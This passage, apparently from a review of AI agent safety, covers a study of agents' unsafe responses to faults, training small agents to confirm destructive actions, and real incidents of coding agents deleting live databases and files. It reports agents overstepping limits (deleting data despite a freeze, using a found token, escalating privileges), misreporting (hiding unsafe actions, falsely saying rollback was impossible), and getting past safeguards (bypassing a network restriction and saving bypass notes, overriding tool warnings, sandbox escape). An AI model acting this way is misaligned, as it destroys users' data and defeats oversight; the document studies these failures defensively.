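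A better test of causation would stop the agents from exploring and check whether the harm disappears. In a preliminary calculation of this kind, the researchers worked out what would have happened if every run had ended after a fixed number of steps.

| Maximum number of steps | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
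| 20 | 5% | 4% |

A limit of three steps would still have let 30% of the meltdowns happen, because some agents did something unsafe almost at once. A limit strict enough to prevent half of the meltdowns would interrupt a third of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. Using a limit on consecutive actions, like the one Osogami proposed, to guard against everyday errors would therefore stop a lot of useful work.

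### Exploring without learning

An agent that looks for a missing file in one place after another is exploring, because it tries actions with unknown results and uses each result to choose the next action. In reinforcement learning, an agent explores to improve its policy. The agents in this study did not change their weights, and what such an agent finds out normally lasts only until the end of the run. Like a robot's trial and error, this exploration is unsafe because the agent may do harm before it knows what an action does.

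The lack of lasting learning makes the problem worse in one respect. A robot that learns by trial and error learns to avoid vases after breaking one, but a language-model agent that emails a stranger about a missing file may do it again in its next session because the first email didn't change its policy. Developers also can't confine this kind of exploration to a simulator or a training period, since any new fault can trigger it.

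Agents that keep notes are an exception, but the notes can preserve the wrong lesson. In one pilot run, Claude Code found that a network restriction blocked its task, recorded this in a memory file and stopped. Because it was running in a mode that keeps an agent working until it reaches its goal, it started again and got past the restriction. It then saved instructions for doing so in the same file, where later sessions could read them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. The researchers didn't test whether a later session would use them.

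The agents in this study could have responded to any of the seven faults by reporting the problem and stopping, but they often didn't. This safe action was always available to them, much like the safe setting from which SafeOpt starts.

The requests may have influenced this choice, because the two faults with low meltdown rates left the agent with something to deliver. In the missing-dependency task, the user asked whether a step in the script had run, so "no, it failed" was a complete answer. An incomplete page still contained part of what the user wanted. With the other five faults, an honest agent had nothing to deliver. Jha and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their view that developers have optimised agents for completing tasks without constraining how they recover from errors. They also note that many benchmarks contain only tasks that can be completed, so an agent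 may do well on them and still react badly to an impossible task, which is a form of distributional shift. The runs also contain side effects, because agents emailed strangers and read private files when the requests didn't call for it.

### How much the 65% depends on the study's design

The results are uncertain partly because a language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with its choice of behaviour 96.5% of the time and with its severity grades 89.2% of the time, but they checked it on runs by GPT-5, the model whose runs were used to develop the classification. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded a sample of 150 runs that the first grader had marked as meltdowns, it agreed on 82% of them. If every disagreement was a false alarm by the first grader, the overall meltdown rate would still be about 53%, down from 65%. The first grader's low error rate on error-free runs is limited evidence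 of its accuracy, because those runs contained hardly any troubleshooting that it could mistake for a meltdown.

The choice of faults matters more. Meltdown rates ranged from 11% to 92% depending on the fault, so a different selection could have produced almost any overall figure in that range. Dead links made up 44% of the main runs, but weighting all seven faults equally lowers the average only from 65% to 62%. Nobody knows how often agents meet each fault in ordinary use, so the 65% doesn't estimate the chance that a real error leads to harm. Jha and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound on what can happen. That is reasonable for the range of unsafe behaviours, since they tested only one fault at a time, but it doesn't apply to the rate.

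Open permissions probably raised the rate too. Several of the agent systems had full access to the files and the command line, which the researchers defend as the way many people use them. In the permission-denied task, the agent's account could use administrator rights without a password. A user who had set up a computer this way and then asked for a file's contents might not object to the agent using those rights, but the grader counted it as privilege escalation because the user had not clearly authorised it.

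The harm was mostly potential. A plan alone could count as a meltdown, the emails reached no one, and the container held nothing comparable to the live databases that coding agents have deleted elsewhere. The researchers checked the agents' network connections and found no unauthorised contact with third parties.

OpenAI's models produced 91% of the main runs, so there is little evidence about other companies' models. The Claude pilot used only four faults, which had an average meltdown rate of 83% in the main experiment. In the pilot, 53 of the 80 runs (66%) contained a meltdown, about the same as the overall rate for all faults. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore did somewhat better than the totals suggest, even though half of its runs used the mode that pushes an agent to keep going. That mode increased the number of unsafe behaviours from 39 to 52. Claude also concealed less, leaving 32% of its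 unsafe behaviours out of its final answers.

Anthropic has since tested newer models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's latest Claude models misused credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 0.6–1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Reaching outside the sandbox at all remains much more common. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models did so in a fifth to a third of cases, and that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%.

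### Teaching small agents what their tools do

An agent could explore more safely if it knew which actions it could take back. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models with this aim. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels:

- A pure tool only calculates something, such as the date of next Friday.
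- A read tool looks at information without changing it.
- A write tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- A destructive tool does something final, such as deleting an event, sending an email or paying for an order.

An agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive action. Sending an email counts as destructive because the agent can't undo it. The agent must also read information before changing it, and must not repeat an action that would leave a duplicate, such as creating an event. A program checks these rules by replaying the agent's actions, so the results, unlike those of the meltdown study, don't depend on a language model's judgement.

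The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych trained it on about 6,000 correct solutions from the office and 15,000 public examples of tool use. On new tasks of the same kinds, its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, it took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 such tasks. After training, it took almost none. On a harder set of office tasks, its success rate rose from 52% to 81%.

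The habit of asking did not carry over when the researchers tested the model in an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. The table compares the original model with models trained in four different ways. The last column covers office tasks in which the user wants to reply to someone who never wrote, the closest equivalent to a missing file.

| Training | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive actions in 547 shop tasks | Success when the sender doesn't exist |
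|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 | 74.5% |
| Standard | 82.6% | 24 | 19.1% |
| With labels visible and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 | 25.5% |
| With tasks to decline because a tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 | 57.5% |
| With tasks to decline because the available tool doesn't fit | 73.9% | 64 | 51.1% |

Standard training made the model more successful in the shop but more likely to spend the user's money without asking. The model had apparently learned to confirm before using particular tools, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to run right. One likely reason is that standard training never showed it the labels. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions reduced unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, a difference too small to be meaningful.

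Training also made the model worse at coping with a missing sender. Training it to decline impossible tasks recovered much of this loss, but made it ask for confirmation in the shop even less often. Teaching the model to avoid labelled mistakes didn't solve the problem either. One such method cut unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, but success there fell to 67%. Three smaller models, two of them from other model families, showed the same pattern. Each took one or two unconfirmed actions in the shop before standard training and between 6 and 45 after it.

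None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger models may generalise better. Most of the results come from a single training run. EffectWorld didn't include tools that fail or time out, so it can't show whether an agent that knows what its tools do would behave more safely after the kinds of error in the meltdown study.

A separate program could also use the labels to hold back every destructive action until the user confirms it, much as shields block a robot's unsafe moves. This would work even if the model had never learned to ask, but the program would need an accurate label for each action. A calendar tool that deletes events has one obvious effect, whereas a command line can read a file, change it or destroy it, so a single label for the whole tool is of little use. Several of the agents in the meltdown study could use a command line without restriction.

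## Coding agents that deleted live data

The agents in the meltdown study worked in a container that held nothing valuable. Coding agents in ordinary use often have access to a command line, working passwords and a business's live data. Between July 2025 and September 2026, four developers reported that an agent had deleted data they were using. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported a similar loss at a television production, though the broadcaster denies that AI was involved.

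Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data and the companies whose products they used, and both have an interest in who gets blamed. Some accounts also quote the agent's own explanation, but a language model composes this after the event, so it may sound plausible without identifying the real cause.

### Eleven warnings at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes software from customers' descriptions. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent not to change anything, and had repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent still deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

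The agent deleted the data after some database queries returned nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025). It also apologised for destroying months of work, although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days.

The agent could reach the live records because Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and real customers. The clearest false belief in this case was Lemkin's, since he hadn't known the database was shared.

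The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the project back to an earlier version because it had destroyed every version. The rollback did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent's false statement put the data at further risk, since a user who believed it would have had no reason to try the rollback.

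### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane).

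The agent found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume contained the live database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

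Crane published his statement about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's computer and used it to delete a live volume, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's system carried out the command immediately. Railway later recovered the data. Crane confirmed this on 27 April in a message that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

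Other details are less certain. The figure of nine seconds comes from Crane alone. He wrote that the volume's backups disappeared with it, leaving him with a copy three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. At least one usable copy must have survived, though it is unclear which. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

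Some press reports added errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product, and describes a 30-hour outage. According to Crane's statement, 30 hours was how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. By then he had restored the old copy, and his customers were working again with three months of records missing. The missing records still caused considerable harm. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day reconstructing them from payment records, calendars and emails.

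In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer reports deleting the wrong volume with the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the website, but could not undo one made with the command.

### A live database used as a disposable one

The third loss took ten minutes. A developer was reworking part of a personal website and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. He let the agent read the code, run commands and fix problems on its own, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 28 July 2026 (*Incident 1676*).

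The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma need a second, disposable database called a shadow database. Prisma replays the project's earlier changes there to work out what structure the real database should have. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, by Prisma's Madden (2026), explains that Prisma first erases whatever the shadow database contains, without asking. The agent ran a command that compares two database structures and gave the live database's address as the shadow database.

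Prisma therefore erased all 22 tables, including the user accounts, the reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began rebuilding the database's structure from an outdated list of changes. Two tables were missing from that list, so Prisma did not recreate them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. He recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

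### A test folder with links to live files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One task was to rebuild a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders stored elsewhere.

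Suppose a test folder holds 200 files and one junction, a link to a live folder with 48,000 files. A clean-up program that recognises the junction deletes only the 200 files and the link, but one that treats it as an ordinary folder follows it and deletes the 48,000 live files too. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the clean-up script in this incident, which the agent had written itself, treated the junction as an ordinary folder.

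TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that a script deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, and left the history unrecoverable. Other developers criticised the lack of a backup on another computer. The evidence for this case is thin because it comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

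Two Tom's Hardware reports from August describe similar losses. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer was testing protection against this kind of accident.

### A television season

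The finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared about a month before the show was due to premiere on the Swedish broadcaster TV4. Örn (2026) reports in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that anonymous sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server. TV4 initially confirmed a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

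After an investigation, TV4 blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster has explicitly denied that an agent deleted the reality show's edit, Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The backup had also failed, so the editors have to start again from the raw footage. The premiere is now planned for 2027, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*.

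Nobody has reported what task the supposed agent had or which commands it ran. The case is therefore weak evidence about agents, though it shows how much harm a failed backup can cause.

### Four causes

| Incident | Lost | Recovered | Goal left something out | False belief | Excess permissions | Missing backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | About 2,400 records | Yes | No | The user's | Yes | No |
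| PocketOS | Live database | Yes, by 27 April | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Personal website | 22 tables | Mostly | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Stock-options software | 48,218 files and their history | Not the history | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Television season | Finished edit | Raw footage survived | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

Of the possible causes, an incomplete goal explains these deletions the least. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. At PocketOS, the agent quoted a rule against running irreversible Git commands unless the user requested them. That rule didn't cover deleting a volume, which isn't a Git command, but the agent had also been told not to guess.

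A longer list of things to protect would probably not have helped on the personal website or in the stock-options project. An agent told not to delete the live database will still delete it if it mistakes that database for a disposable copy. An impact penalty has the same weakness, because an agent that thinks it is deleting a disposable copy will expect only a small penalty.

The false beliefs did harm because the agents had the access to act on them. Whether the loss was permanent depended on backups. Recovery from a stored copy has been reported for every loss except the television edit and the one where the files and their history were on the same computer.

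### Narrower permissions

A token that can't delete anything protects the data even if the agent misjudges the situation. At PocketOS, the instructions didn't prevent the deletion, but a token that worked only for domains would have prevented it. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems the agent connects to must enforce the limits.

Abdelwahab lists Railway tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project or environment. These scopes restrict where a token works, but not which operations it allows. Even if Crane had limited his token to the live environment, where he needed it to manage domains, the agent might still have been able to delete the live volume with it. Crane therefore wants providers to limit tokens by operation as well.

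Railway also has a connection for agents, which requires the user to log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may reach. It offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no long-lived token on the computer. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only while the agent uses this connection. An agent with a command line can still search the computer for an older token, as the one at PocketOS did. Agents can also get around the permissions they were given. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

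Madden concedes that no database tool can stop a program that has the password from connecting directly. Prisma plans to solve this with a service that makes database changes itself, so the agent never needs the password.

### Separate test copies

After the deletion, Replit began giving each app one database for development and another for real customers, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the two databases run on different infrastructure. This separation would have protected Lemkin's records, because the agent would have had only test data to delete.

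PocketOS, however, already had a separate staging environment, and its agent was working there when it found a token that also worked outside it. The website's agent destroyed live data through a mechanism meant for a disposable database, and the stock-options project's test environment contained links to the live files. A test copy protects live data only if no link, address or password leads from the copy to the live data. Someone has to check this again whenever the system changes, since a new junction or a forgotten token can reconnect them.

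### Confirmation before destructive commands

In the office benchmark described earlier, telling agents to ask a person for confirmation prevented more than half of the unauthorised changes. But an agent can ignore such an instruction, and a confirmation step built into a tool can be easy to bypass.

Older Prisma tools warned that a command would destroy data, then named the option that turns the warning off. Madden describes agents adding this option to make a command succeed. In one case, a request to change a single field led to the loss of 87 tables. Prisma later changed its tool so that when it detects an agent, it refuses the most destructive commands until a person consents.

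Version 8 goes further, with no command for resetting a database and no need for a shadow database. Each planned change records which version of the database it starts from and will not run on any other. If an update would destroy data, the tool lists exactly what would be lost and stops, but an agent could still use an option to accept the listed losses. Madden's article promotes this version and gives no figures on how often the new checks prevent a loss.

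Software meant to restrain an agent can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent deleted files and stopped programs after its user told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a serious bug in the mode that should limit the agent to planning. SaaStr had a related complaint about Replit's planning mode, which lets people discuss changes safely but doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent is allowed to work again.

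A confirmation request also helps only if somebody reads it, and the evidence on whether people do is indirect. Anthropic's study of its own users, described earlier, found that people give up manual approval more often as they gain experience, but it didn't measure whether those who kept it read the requests they approved. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, but interrupting is of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

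In Anthropic's sample, only about one action in 125 appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asks for approval before every action, a person who approves every request without reading it will usually be right, because people could undo almost all of the actions. That is a reason to expect careless approval. Asking only before irreversible actions makes each request more worth reading, but the software then has to recognise those actions.

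In some of these incidents, a person reviewing the command would have struggled to spot the danger. The command that erased the website's database, "migrate diff", has the stated purpose of comparing. The reviewer would have had to notice that one of the addresses in it belonged to the live database. A request to clean up a test folder would have looked just as harmless. A dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it, gives the reviewer more information. A list of 48,000 files for a small test folder would probably have made the developer stop.

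### Delayed deletion and backups

Delayed deletion lets users reverse a mistake they notice only after the command has been given. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by command, so users can now cancel the deletion of a volume during that time. Crane discovered his loss within minutes on a Friday afternoon, so this delay would have allowed him to reverse it. If he had first noticed on Monday morning, the delay would already have ended.

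The delay can confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user of the new system, meirelon, saw volumes still listed after deleting them, concluded that the command had failed, and kept repeating it. Railway had emailed a link for cancelling the deletion. An agent that checks only the list could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command, so the system needs to reply that the deletion is scheduled.

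Railway's delay also protects only whole volumes and projects. An agent that connects to a database and erases its tables leaves the volume in place, so there is no volume deletion to cancel. For the same reason, a similar delay at the website's provider would not have helped. People then need a backup that is out of reach of whatever destroyed the original.

Suppose an agent's restrictions fail to stop one in ten attempted harmful deletions, and one backup in ten is unusable. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 100 causes a permanent loss. If the deletion also destroys the backup, the figure is one in ten, the same as with no backup. Crane had thought of his volume backups as protection, but according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups. The stock-options project had a similar risk because its Git history was stored next to the files.

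People also need to test their backups and know how to restore them without the agent's help. The television production had a backup system, but it failed. Lemkin had a working rollback, but the agent told him it didn't exist. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

### Agents that repair the damage

If prevention fails, an agent might be able to help with the repair. In April 2026, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how people want it to do so. They describe a repair as a sequence of actions τ that leads from a harmful state to a safe one. The agent should

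maximise the expected value of R(τ), subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

where s_T is the final state, S_safe is the set of safe states, and R scores how well people would judge the whole repair. The score matters because there are usually several ways to reach safety. After installing a malicious update, for example, an agent could disconnect the computer and stop the harmful program within seconds, or erase the disk and reinstall everything. The second method is more thorough but takes longer and may destroy the user's work.

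To find out what people value in a repair plan, the researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices. They drew eight criteria from the answers, including speed, likelihood of success, side harms and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. How much the criteria mattered depended on the situation. For example, good communication mattered more when the harm involved mental-health support.

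Agreement between two people rating the same pair was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that no single answer is correct, but it also means that a system trained on the average judgement will often disagree with a particular user.

They used the judgements to train a model that scores repair plans. The agent writes several plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. To test it, they built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on Ubuntu computers, such as recovering files or stopping a malicious program. Human judges rated its repairs 120 Elo points above those of the agent without this help, so on the usual Elo scale people would prefer the new system's repair about 67% of the time. Its repairs also rated 45 points above those of an agent that chose its plans using the written criteria, which corresponds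 to a preference of about 56%.

These ratings measure which repair people preferred, not how often lost data was recovered. The study also assumes that something else has already detected the harm. That assumption would have held on the personal website, where the agent recognised the damage itself. But planning cannot reach a safe state that no longer exists. In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) notes that the stock-options agent had deleted data that might have helped to undo its changes.

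An agent can also make things worse when it tries to fix a mistake. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent often keeps going. In August, the agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup was trying to undo an earlier error when it erased everything. The website's agent did better by stopping and telling the developer, who could then look for copies before anything overwrote them.
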